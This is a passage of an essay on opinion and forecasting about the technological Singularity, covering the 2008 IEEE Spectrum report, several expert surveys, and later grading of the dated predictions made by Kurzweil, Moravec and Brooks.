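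The claim about behaviour can be tested one task at a time. Anyone who thinks computation can't produce intelligence has to name a task that computers will never master. Brooks did so in 2001 when he listed what vision programs couldn't do, and programs can now do much of what he listed. Sharkey did so in 2009 when he said that no AI system could tell a combatant from an innocent person, a claim that a fair test could refute. Progress so far doesn't prove that computers will master the remaining tasks, which may be harder. Robots still don't have the dexterity of a 6-year-old, though most people expected them to by now.

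Answering Vinge's question wouldn't settle how brains work or whether machines have experience. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, but that didn't lead anyone to conclude that Kasparov did the same. Gelernter defines consciousness as private states with no outward function. By that definition, a machine without consciousness could still do everything that a person does, so even if his argument is sound, it gives no reason to think that any task will remain one only people can do.

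Care of the elderly may be the one exception, depending on what people want. Sharkey told *New Scientist* that the elderly need love and human contact, and that a robot companion would not meet that need for him. *Artificial Intelligence Update* replied that people were already growing attached to very basic machines. If most customers agree with Sharkey, care will remain a human job however skilled robots become, because customers will be paying for someone who actually cares.

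## How opinion divided among engineers and scientists

Brooks, Horgan, Nordmann, Jones, Koch and Tononi all gave their views in a special report on the Singularity that *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for electrical engineers, published in June 2008. Zorpette wrote in the introduction that the magazine had taken up the subject because the science press kept running respectful and credulous articles about it, which he thought had "gone on too long". He said editors could run them without embarrassment because the advocates had impressive achievements, though usually not in neuroscience or biology. He also regretted the fixation on escaping death, because he believed computers were about to become extraordinarily powerful and start merging with biology whether or not anyone lived forever.

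He invited people who had done notable work on the topics the prediction depends on, mostly people who had not publicly taken a side. Besides the six above, they included Hanson on economics and the semiconductor researcher Bill Arnold. Vinge, who had publicly taken a side, wrote the closing piece. Kurzweil did not write an essay, though the magazine quoted him in an article about a teenage student he had worked with.

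Readers disagreed about whether the issue was mostly favorable or skeptical. In *IEEE Special Report On the Singularity*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, jbcarr83 (2008) thought most of the articles supported the view that the Singularity would happen. In *IEEE Spectrum issue on the Singularity* (2008), a sympathetic blogger found "a great deal of skepticism". Both readings are defensible, because Zorpette, Koch, Tononi and Brooks all expected people to build conscious machines eventually, but none of them expected uploading to arrive in time to save anyone then alive.

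### True believers, atheists and agnostics

Paul Wallich compiled a two-page chart for IEEE Spectrum, *Who's who in the singularity* (2008). The announcement of the report to which Zorpette and Horgan contributed promised a scorecard of "true believers, atheists, and agnostics", and Wallich used colours to show who belonged to each group.

Wallich coloured Nick Bostrom green, for a true believer who thought the Singularity would happen within 30 years, but quoted him as giving less than a 50 percent probability to superintelligence by 2033. Bostrom pointed out the mismatch in an online comment. He added that he did not endorse the argument Wallich had presented as central to his view, that people would one day kick themselves for not having brought the Singularity about sooner.

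The label and the estimate don't strictly contradict each other, because someone could think superintelligence slightly less likely than not by 2033 and slightly more likely than not by 2038, thirty years from 2008. But the colour doesn't show that Bostrom thought the next 25 years would probably pass without it. Someone 95 percent sure that it would arrive in that time would have been the same shade of green. "Believer" also suggests someone who looks forward to the event, while Bostrom had been writing for years about how superintelligence might wipe out humanity.

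The magazine also printed short statements from well-known scientists and technologists. These are a better guide than the colours because most contributors explained what they doubted. The table draws on the version of the report that contains the pieces by Zorpette and Horgan. It also includes three roboticists, based on Brooks's essay in the same issue and on what Moravec and Sharkey told other magazines in 2008 and 2009.

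| Person | View | What he or she rejected or doubted |
|---|---|---|
| T. J. Rodgers, head of the chip maker Cypress Semiconductor | If singularities existed, we would have seen one by now | That it is possible |
| Steven Pinker, psychologist | Being able to imagine a future is no evidence for it | That there is any reason to expect it |
| Noel Sharkey, roboticist | The mind may be a physical system that no computer can recreate | That computation is enough |
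| Gordon Moore, co-founder of Intel | Unlikely, at least for a long time, because people do much more than think | The date, and that intellect is enough |
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | It might happen, but probably not in the next couple of centuries | The date |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | Human-level AI will come, though probably not before 2030 | A sudden change |
| Jeff Hawkins, founder of Numenta | People will build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly | Runaway growth |
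| Eric Hahn, former technology chief of Netscape | An exciting problem, but better health and education would achieve more | Its importance |
| Esther Dyson, technology investor | The interesting singularity will come from biology | Machines as the route |
| Jim Fruchterman, engineer and social entrepreneur | A major shift in the pace of technology is plausible | Forecasts of how society will change |
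| Gordon Bell, computer designer at Microsoft | Basically supports the idea | How one exponential trend would hand over to the next |
| John Casti, mathematician | Scientifically sound, and it will end human dominance | Only the time frame |
| Hans Moravec, roboticist | Robots will match people by 2040 | Nothing essential |

The three roboticists disagreed widely, and so did people at Intel. Moore called himself a sceptic, while Rattner, the company's technology chief, expected machines to catch up with people by 2050. Some people with different labels in the table held similar views. Hofstadter and Casti both expected people to lose their place as the highest form of intelligence on Earth if the Singularity happened, and they differed mainly over when it would happen.

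The arguments in the statements vary in quality. Rodgers compared singularities to extraterrestrial life, which he thought we would have noticed by now, but this can't count against an event that its advocates place in the future. Pinker listed domed cities, jet packs and nuclear-powered cars, which he had heard about as a child and which never arrived. These examples are a good reply to anyone whose only evidence is that a future can be vividly imagined, but Kurzweil had a century of data on computing. Pinker was more to the point when he said that processing power is not "pixie dust", because here he challenged the step from fast hardware to intelligent software. Moore admitted that he did not know why he felt as he did, but gave one of the better reasons in the collection, that people manipulate the world with their fingers and bodies as well as thinking about it.

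The neuroscientists Horgan interviewed for his essay agreed with one another more than the technologists did. Eric Kandel, a Nobel laureate at Columbia University, said no one had "the foggiest notion" how a brain makes a conscious mind. Another laureate, Gerald Edelman, thought singularitarians vastly underestimated the brain's complexity. Wolf Singer, of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, called an imminent Singularity science fiction. Steven Rose, of Britain's Open University, said claims of near-term uploading were "pretty much crap", though he expected drugs, implants and perhaps genetic engineering to improve people's brains considerably. Horgan was a sceptic, however, and he chose whom to quote. Most of these remarks also concern copying a brain, so they don't show what neuroscientists thought about machines that work in some other way.

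*IEEE Spectrum* asked technologists about brainlike computers again in June 2017. Crowder (2017) reported that one expected computers to match the human brain by 2029, while another thought it might take "many hundred years".

### Three conferences, three answers

Nobody polled a representative sample of AI researchers in these years. The best-known figures come from people who attended three conferences.

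| Conference | Who answered | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, Dartmouth College, July 2006 | 123 participants, including students | Machines can simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence" | Within 50 years: 23 votes. More than 50 years: 50. Never: 50 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 participants, 17 of them doing AI research | AI passes the Turing test | Median date for a 50 percent chance: 2040 |
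| Winter Intelligence, Oxford, January 2011 | 35 participants | AI can replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | Median date for a 50 percent chance: 2050 |

AI@50 marked half a century since the Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field. Participants voted with wireless devices, but the organisers did not publish the results. Müller and Bostrom (2016) obtained some of them and printed them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Fewer than one participant in five thought that machines could simulate all of human intelligence within 50 years, even though the question asked for the earliest date.

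The wording probably made the answers more pessimistic. "Every other aspect" echoes the conjecture, in the proposal for the original workshop, that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, suggests that some people took the phrase to include consciousness. The answers to two other questions from the same day support his suggestion. One was when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to create "machine simulation of human thought". Of 89 voters, 44 said within 50 years or already, and only 19 said never. When the organisers asked the same about the brain's architecture, 51 of 110 said within 50 years and 15 said never. So about half the voters expected people to know enough to simulate human thought by 2056, but at most half as many expected machines to simulate every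 aspect of intelligence by then. Some may have expected a delay between knowing enough and having a working machine, but that can't explain why "never" was so much more popular in the question about every aspect of intelligence than in the other two.

Muehlhauser also pointed out that many of the voters were probably students, since DARPA had paid for several dozen graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to attend. But the veterans of 1956 were no closer to agreement. John McCarthy, who had named the field, thought human-level AI was likely but not certain by 2056. Oliver Selfridge didn't expect it by then, and Trenchard More thought machines were very unlikely ever to match human imagination. Ray Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off. Kurzweil told the same conference that a machine would pass the Turing test within 25 years, and many participants disagreed.

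The 2009 survey reached a very different group, at a conference for people trying to build artificial general intelligence directly, when most AI researchers worked on narrower problems. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) published the answers in *How long until human-level AI?*, and one of the three, Ben Goertzel, had helped to found the conference series. The survey was on paper and was not anonymous. The median dates respondents gave for a 50 percent chance of AI reaching each milestone were 2030 for passing a nine-year-old's school exams, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The Turing test requires a machine to pass for a person in typed conversation, and respondents who asked which version the survey meant were told to consider an hour-long one.

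AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that respondents brought their predicted dates forward by only a few years when they imagined up to $100 billion in extra funding, which suggests they thought progress was limited more by a lack of ideas than by a lack of money. Although nearly all had worked in the field, they also disagreed about the order of the milestones. Some expected machines to do Nobel-level science before they could hold an ordinary conversation.

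Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) reported the Oxford results. It used a demanding definition of machine intelligence that included scientific creativity, common sense and social skills. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance of such a machine by 2028, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2150. Two people thought it impossible. Many gave high probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad consequences, so opinion about the outcome was divided within individual answers as well as between people. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the whole exercise "with a large grain of salt".

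They also asked respondents how likely IBM's computer Watson was to beat the two best human champions at *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show full of puns, in a match a month later. The median respondent gave Watson a 64.5 percent chance, and it won. One result can't show whether the group was well calibrated, but it gives no sign that people at this conference accepted computer companies' claims uncritically.

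### How the guest list affected the results

Surveys about AI timelines can be skewed by who takes part, since someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible has little reason to attend a conference about building it. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* separates polls of people who worked on AGI or thought about it a lot from polls that reached beyond them, such as AI@50. Even a large survey can be skewed this way. According to AI Impacts, the futurist Bruce Klein collected 888 answers from unspecified "friends" in an informal online survey in 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom described the respondents as mainly optimists, and the respondents' median date for AI surpassing people fell between 2030 and 2050.

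Dartmouth asked different questions from the other two conferences, so selection can't account for the whole difference in their results. Voters at Dartmouth chose from a few fixed periods, so someone who expected success in 51 years gave the same answer as someone who expected it in 500. Respondents at Oxford named a year for each of three probabilities. Müller and Bostrom came closer to isolating the effect of the group in 2012 and 2013, when they put the same questions to several groups. Forty-six percent of respondents from AGI conferences thought that whole brain emulation might contribute most to human-level AI, compared with none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors. The two groups' median dates for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI were only ten years apart, 2040 and 2050. But only 29 of the 100 cited authors replied, and those who considered the question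 silly were perhaps the most likely to ignore it.

Pew Research Center found a similar division when it asked internet experts about a future in which autonomous technology escaped human control. Most of the dismissive answers came from people who wrote code and built networks. They knew how often software fails, but they were not necessarily experts on how research might progress over several decades.

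### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, came closest to giving an official opinion. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, set up a panel on long-term AI futures. About two dozen researchers took part, including roboticists such as Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team that developed the self-driving car Stanley. In February 2009 they met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975.

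In its interim report of August 2009, the panel expressed general scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. It nevertheless wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce surprises. It also suggested explaining to the public why researchers thought the radical outcomes unlikely.

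The panel's members were experts with no special attachment to AGI, so their scepticism is useful evidence about mainstream opinion, though less useful for judging the Singularity itself. In its published summary, the panel gave no probabilities or dates and did not say which step of Good's argument its members thought would fail. A reader could not tell whether they doubted that machines would ever design better machines, or only that it would happen in their lifetimes.

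### The rapture of the nerds

When Horvitz discussed the panel with *The New York Times* in July 2009, he likened the appeal of such predictions to that of the Rapture, in which some Protestants believe God will lift the faithful to heaven as the end of the world approaches. Zorpette had used the comparison the year before, and Horgan had called the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision".

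Scholars later worked out the comparison with religion in more detail. In 2010 the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared the forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. He found the same pattern of a troubled present, a coming transformation of the world, and new, purified bodies for the people who enter it. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) list half a dozen critics who accused Kurzweil of religious argument, including the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord and, perhaps surprisingly, Bostrom.

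Kurzweil's own statements made it easy to compare the Singularity to religion. He called it humanity's "destiny" and treated increasing order as the universe's purpose. In his account, intelligence eventually spreads out from Earth and turns matter and energy throughout the cosmos into the best possible computer. He answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

The comparison with religion fits some versions of the Singularity much better than others. Uploading is meant to give people eternal life, and Kurzweil's cosmic history has a direction and an end. But Good's argument doesn't involve salvation, and Hanson's is a calculation about wages and growth rates. Kurzweil's dated forecasts about what $1,000 will buy also differ from most prophecy, because anyone can check them against actual prices.

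Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that he had not come to his views by looking for a substitute for religion. He had begun studying trends to time his inventions, so that the parts he needed would be available when he was ready to sell them. His reading machine for the blind had depended on such judgements.

### Dates within the forecaster's lifetime

Zorpette also accused singularitarians of predicting fabulous advances "in a period so conveniently short it offers themselves hope of life everlasting". In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a colleague of Brooks at MIT, had already collected predictions of uploading and noticed that the men who made them tended to choose dates around their own seventieth birthdays. Brooks repeated her observation in his 2002 book. Kevin Kelly later named it the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed something similar.

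The most famous forecasters do not fit the seventieth-birthday version, though their dates are suggestive in another way.

| Forecaster | Year of birth | Prediction | Age that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | 1916 | Ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not by 2000 | 84 |
| Vernor Vinge | 1944 | Singularity by 2030 | 86 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1948 | Human-level AI in 2029 | 81 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1948 | Singularity in 2045 | 97 |
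| Hans Moravec | 1948 | Robots match people by 2040 | 92 |

Each man would need to live longer than average to see his prediction come true, but none would need to break the record for longevity. Kurzweil took large numbers of food supplements every day, hoping to stay healthy until medicine could extend his life indefinitely.

Four well-known men are too few to establish a law, and a date within the forecaster's lifetime proves little by itself, because a 40-year-old who predicts anything within 30 years can expect to see it, whatever the reason for the prediction. If people choose dates to suit their own life expectancy, young forecasters should give later dates than old ones. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute tested this on dated predictions going back to 1950. They compared each date with the forecaster's life expectancy and found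 no sign that predictions clustered near the end of people's lives.

They did find that more than a third of the predictions were for a date 15 to 25 years after the forecast. Müller and Bostrom likewise note that predictions tend to cluster about 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made. The programmer Seth Finkelstein had made the point more bluntly in his answer to Pew: "This is the AI bogeyman. It's always around 20 years away, whatever the year." A date twenty years away is soon enough to interest an audience, but few people will remember the forecast when it falls due. This pattern is a better reason for distrust than the one Zorpette gives, though it applies more to the field as a whole than to Kurzweil, who kept to 2029 as the date approached.

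### Whether motives matter

Singularitarians generally replied to explanations of this kind that a person's reasons for wanting to believe something don't make it false. Yudkowsky argued in December 2007 that even a sound idea attracts foolish supporters, so critics who wanted to refute the intelligence explosion had to answer its best advocates. The blogger who reviewed the *Spectrum* issue similarly complained that the contributors had aimed their scorn at immortality, uploading and runaway AI, which distracted everyone from more important questions.

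The reply is logically correct. Even if Kurzweil takes 250 pills a day because he is afraid of dying, his fear doesn't affect the price of computing in 2026. Wanting the Singularity also doesn't always lead people to expect it. Horgan and Aaronson both shared Kurzweil's wish but rejected his timetable. Horgan opened his essay in *IEEE Spectrum* (2008) by describing his grey hair and bad knee at 54, and said he would love to believe. Aaronson wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* that he would hesitate for about five seconds before pressing a button that ended loneliness, disease and death.

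A forecaster's motives matter when the forecast depends on judgements that nobody else can check. Kurzweil decided how much growth counted as the Singularity, and Modis had shown how freely people could choose the milestones on the historical chart. A forecaster who badly wants an early date may favour it in each such choice without noticing. The same suspicion applies to sceptics, because AI researchers had a professional reason to discourage large claims. They had lived through periods when excessive promises led governments to cut their funding.

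### A disagreement about history

Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about the future of AI mostly disagree about how history works, an explanation that doesn't depend on gullibility or fear of death. "Transformationalists" expect general AI to arrive and change society profoundly, while "skeptics" doubt that it can or will. The two groups disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and what path technology follows over the long run.

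*Machines of Loving Grace* also separates strong transformationalists, who regard the change as inevitable, from weak ones, who consider it likely. It says Kurzweil, its main example of the strong position, claims that his law proves the Singularity is inevitable as well as likely. Bostrom is its example of the weak position, because he made his forecast conditional on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. Had Wallich used this distinction, he would not have given Bostrom a green label. Kurzweil also had much more to prove than Bostrom, because one plausible way for the process to stall is enough to refute a claim that the Singularity is inevitable, but only makes it less likely.

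Belief can also influence the outcome. Fisher and Severini point out that anyone who accepts Vinge's argument about competitive advantage has a reason to try to build superhuman machines first, and so helps create the race Vinge expected.

Their best evidence that such views don't depend on computers is the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general, based on the rate at which coal output was doubling. He later extended it to human thought and calculated that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams reasoned much as Kurzweil did a century later, but without computer chips, a theory of computation or the idea of a thinking machine.

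Many of the 2008 statements fit this account. Pinker used jet packs, and Nordmann his car-owning grandmother, to make claims about what usually happens to predicted technologies and how fast life has changed. The account fits other statements less well. Hawkins argued about how machines acquire experience, Jones about how water behaves at small scales, and Brooks about what robots could recognise and pick up. Experiments can settle such questions, and engineers have since settled some. Adams's own forecast depended on coal output, which people could measure and which did not keep doubling at the rate he had observed.

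## How the predictions on both sides turned out

Adams, who died in 1918, predicted a straight line to infinity for 2025, but the year passed without one. Kurzweil, Moravec and Brooks also dated their predictions, and enough of those dates have passed for other people to grade all three men. Kurzweil offers the most to grade because his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* makes separate predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

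### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded himself on 147 predictions for 2009. He marked 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups add up to 127, or 86 percent, a figure his admirers often repeat. By "essentially correct" he meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a year or two. He thought this was fair because he had made the forecasts by decade and his critics usually claimed he was wrong by decades or centuries.

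Kurzweil had already graded a shorter list of 108 predictions from the same book. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he counted 89 as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, or 94 percent in total.

Stuart Armstrong, who had also tested whether forecasters choose dates within their own lifetimes, asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 independently, and published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2013. He split the predictions into 172 statements and gave them to each volunteer in a different random order. Nine people returned 531 ratings on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong allowed Kurzweil two extra years, until the end of 2011. He told the volunteers not to give vague statements the benefit of the doubt, and to ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. A second group,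 recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, chose which statements to grade.

| Who graded | Statements | Right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |

In the table, "right" includes predictions that Kurzweil rated "essentially correct" and those that the volunteers rated "weakly true". Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at judging his own record.

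The volunteers could have been wrong too. They came mostly from online forums, and some may not have known what was on sale in 2011, which would have lowered Kurzweil's score. One reader proposed giving other volunteers the same predictions in reverse, so that "technology X will be ubiquitous" became "technology X will not be ubiquitous". If the two approval ratings totaled more than 100 percent, the volunteers were being too generous. Armstrong's study had no such control. It also had no baseline, since nobody knows how well an ordinary engineer's predictions from 1999 would have scored. Armstrong had also told the volunteers to give easy predictions full credit.

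### How wording changed the score

Three of the predictions show how the same facts could produce such different grades.

The first prediction was that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to their computers, that they would still use keyboards, and that the software would be far more accurate than human transcribers. Kurzweil marked this partially correct because dictation apps had just become popular on the iPhone. Armstrong, who graded ten predictions himself before recruiting anyone else, marked it false because he had never seen anyone dictate a document and tests showed that the software still made more mistakes than people. Only the claim about keyboards was correct for 2009. In 2016, seven years after the predicted date, Microsoft reported that its software had matched professional transcribers on a standard set of telephone conversations. Most people still type more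 than they dictate.

Kurzweil also wrote that "cables are disappearing", and that mice, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard would communicate wirelessly. He marked this correct, pointing out that he had not said the cables would already be gone. Armstrong looked at the tangle of cables in his own office and rated the prediction weakly true. One of his readers judged each device separately and thought Kurzweil was right about microphones, wrong about displays and mostly wrong about mice, printers and keyboards. The graders largely agreed about how many cables people still had, but they interpreted "disappearing" differently.

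Kurzweil's third prediction was that idle computers linked over the Internet would form virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain, which he then put at 20 petaflops, or 20 quadrillion calculations per second. He marked this correct too. His main example was Folding@home, a Stanford project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers. It was running at 3.9 petaflops, less than a fifth of his estimate for a brain.

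Kurzweil was more careful about a similar prediction, that a single supercomputer would reach 20 petaflops by 2009. He marked it essentially correct because IBM was building such a machine, Sequoia, which was due to start running in 2012. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 2009 ran at about 1.8 petaflops, so the prediction was too high by a factor of 11. If performance doubles every year, that is the same as being about three and a half years early. The prediction would also have been false under Armstrong's deadline, because the fastest machine at the end of 2011 ran at 10.5 petaflops.

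Other predictions could hardly have failed. Kurzweil gave himself full credit for writing that research on reverse engineering the brain "has been initiated" and that interest in neural networks was increasing. He also predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing, and his evidence included a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. A forecaster who makes enough predictions like these will have a high success rate even if the difficult ones fail.

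### His predictions for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise, with 34 volunteers assessing 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that the volunteers rated 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false, and could not decide about the rest. That makes 24 percent of Kurzweil's twenty-year forecasts true or weakly true, compared with 42 percent of his ten-year forecasts.

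Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality did worst. The volunteers unanimously judged five statements false, all about realistic contact at a distance. He expected that in 2019 telephone calls would routinely project three-dimensional images into people's eyes, and a caller could seem physically present. He also expected that equipment simulating touch over the whole body would be widely available, and that people would often prefer it for sex even when their partner was nearby.

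The volunteers gave their highest rating to the statement that a human underclass would still be an issue. Kurzweil's second-highest-rated prediction, which was more impressive for 1999, was that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place at a distance by 2019. Both predictions failed, but they came true for a while in 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic closed schools and offices. The technology had been good enough for years, but people had preferred to meet in person. This makes it hard to predict daily life from Kurzweil's curves, because even a correct forecast of what computers can do doesn't establish whether people will want it.

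In 2020, a reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that Kurzweil had expected too much change in hardware and biology, such as carbon nanotube chips, but had done much better on software. Accurate speech recognition and live machine translation had arrived, though only in the previous few years. Few people in 1999 would have predicted them from the methods then in use.

Some readers suspected that Kurzweil was right about what would happen but wrong about when. If his forecasts run ten years late, his predictions for 2019 should mostly be true in 2029, and the human-level AI he predicted for 2029 should arrive in 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, counting from 1999, those dates become 2039 and 2059. Nobody has enough data to choose between these two rules, and a single rule is unlikely to fit both chatbots and nanotubes.

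### Moravec's four generations of robots

Moravec made fewer predictions, but they were easier to check. In his 1999 book *Robot*, he described four generations of general-purpose robots, each with a computer about as powerful as the brain of a particular kind of animal.

| Expected by | Comparable brain | New ability | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Lizard | Does many simple chores when programmed | Companies sold separate machines for single chores |
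| 2020 | Mouse | Learns from experience on the job | Laboratories had trainable robots, but households did not |
| 2030 | Monkey | Practises tasks in simulation before trying them | Common in laboratories |
| 2040 | Human | Reasons | Still open |

In *Scientific American* the same year, Moravec said that the first generation would be as big as people and would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. His central claim was that one machine would do all of these chores, and no company sold such a machine in 2010, though a grader as generous as Kurzweil could give him credit for vacuuming. The first two predictions were wrong, even with the two extra years that Armstrong allowed.

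Moravec was right about when computers would be powerful enough. By his own figures, ordinary personal computers of 2008 already had more power than his lizard robot needed. But he wrongly assumed that programmers would be able to use that power to give a robot a lizard's skills within a few years.

Some abilities also arrived in a different order than Moravec predicted. In 2019, OpenAI showed a robot hand that could not have dusted a shelf but had learned in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. Moravec had not expected robots to learn this way until his monkey-level generation of 2030. Today's robots have some of the abilities he predicted for several generations, but not all those he predicted for the first.

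### Brooks in 2017

In his 2008 essay, Brooks suspected that human-level AI would not arrive before 2030. He was much more pessimistic by June 2017, when *IEEE Spectrum* asked a group of technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain. Kurzweil gave his usual date, 2029. Brooks changed the question to when machines would be recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as people, and answered that this would take well over a hundred years, perhaps many hundred.

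Kurzweil and Brooks were answering slightly different questions. A machine could do everything Kurzweil expected without being conscious, and there is no agreed test for consciousness. But the change of wording can't fully explain the change in Brooks's dates, because in 2008 he said machines might acquire his four child-level abilities in as little as ten years.

In his September 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks explained why he thought other people's forecasts were too early. He opened with a prediction from a news story that robots would cut the number of American grounds and maintenance workers from a million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. He wrote that no robots were doing those jobs at the time.

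The first sin Brooks listed was to overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, a tendency the futurist Roy Amara had described. His example was GPS, which the US military began to build in 1978 to guide weapons and nearly cancelled several times. Decades later, people used it for purposes ranging from jogging to synchronising electricity grids. The second was to imagine a future technology so far beyond present ones that nobody can say what its limits are. A believer can then answer every objection by saying that the technology will be powerful enough.

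The third mistake was to confuse performance with competence. If a person says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, we assume they know what shape a frisbee is, roughly how far someone can throw one and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 had none of this knowledge. The fourth, related mistake was to use words such as "learn" as if they meant the same thing for machines and people. The remaining three were to extend exponential trends too far, to imagine one new invention arriving in an otherwise unchanged world, as happens in films, and to assume people will adopt new technology quickly.

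Nine years later, some of these warnings have held up better than others. Brooks was right about how quickly machines with moving parts are adopted. Software spread much faster, and by a common estimate ChatGPT gained 100 million users within about two months of its release in November 2022. The frisbee example is out of date, because any leading AI model can now label the photograph and answer all of his questions about it. The general warning is still useful, because a model that can answer those questions may fail at a visual puzzle that a six-year-old finds easy.

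### Brooks's dated list

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will have just turned 95. Most gave a "no earlier than" year, before which he did not expect the event to happen. He also gave a latest date for some and marked others "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

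Brooks published his latest review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, in the summer of 2026. He settled seven more predictions early, six in his own favour. He admitted that the seventh, that companies would be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, had been too optimistic. That left 19 predictions open, none due before 2030.

| Prediction | Brooks's date | Position in summer 2026 |
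|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo was aiming for ten cities by the end of the year |
| Electric cars are 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A robot helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one such task |
| Robots carry parcels from the van into the house | Not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
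| An AI system has an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 | Open |
| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |
| A robot understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

Brooks (2026) wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that his predictions had held up well but that he had been a little too optimistic, which surprised some readers who had taken him for a pessimist. He had hoped, for example, that governments would respond to the shortage of care workers by funding research on robots for the elderly, but they had not.

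His predictions were much easier to get right than Kurzweil's because of their form. When progress is slow, a forecast that something will happen by 2009 turns out wrong, while a forecast that it will not happen before 2028 turns out right, and is equally correct whether the event comes in 2028 or 2080. Most ambitious technologies arrive late, so a sceptic who writes "no earlier than" beside enough of them will build up a good record without knowing when any of them will arrive.

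Brooks also interpreted some of his own wording generously. In 2018 he wrote that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Waymo has offered such rides to the public in San Francisco since June 2024. On a plain reading, the prediction failed by eight years. Brooks still lists it as open because he had meant cars that drive themselves with no human help. Waymo's staff can send instructions to a car when its software can't handle a situation, and the company pays gig workers for tasks such as closing a door a passenger left open.

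Brooks has some evidence that remote help matters. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. Many sent requests for remote staff to confirm what they should do, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks's distinction is therefore real, but his original wording did not mention remote staff. For the prediction about 50 cities, he agreed to count services like Waymo's, but there were too few of them to change the result.

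Brooks scored his best-known success generously, much as Kurzweil scored his own predictions. Brooks had predicted that people in AI would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had already published the key idea. Large language models became the next big thing in 2023, and "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced their basic design, appeared in June 2017. Brooks admits that he had no idea it would be language models and was lucky with the year. But language models are very large deep-learning systems, so they are not beyond deep learning in any ordinary sense, and a strict grader would mark the prediction wrong, or at best half right.

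His forecast for conversation was more accurate. In 2018 he predicted that a laboratory would demonstrate, no earlier than 2023, an agent that could keep track of a long conversation without falling into obvious patterns, and that products would follow in 2025. ChatGPT came out a month before 2023 began. Kurzweil had predicted that in 2009 people would make purchases by talking to simulated assistants, and he marked that prediction partially correct.

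Forecasters can also protect their records by leaving predictions out. Brooks disclosed that he had almost predicted that Bitcoin would fall from about $13,000 to $200, but dropped the idea because he knew too little about the subject. Although he had warned against expecting exponential growth to last, he also failed to foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase launches of its Falcon 9, a large and complicated rocket. Launches rose from 46 in its first eight years to a total of 582 by the start of 2026, growth of about 38 percent a year for eight years.

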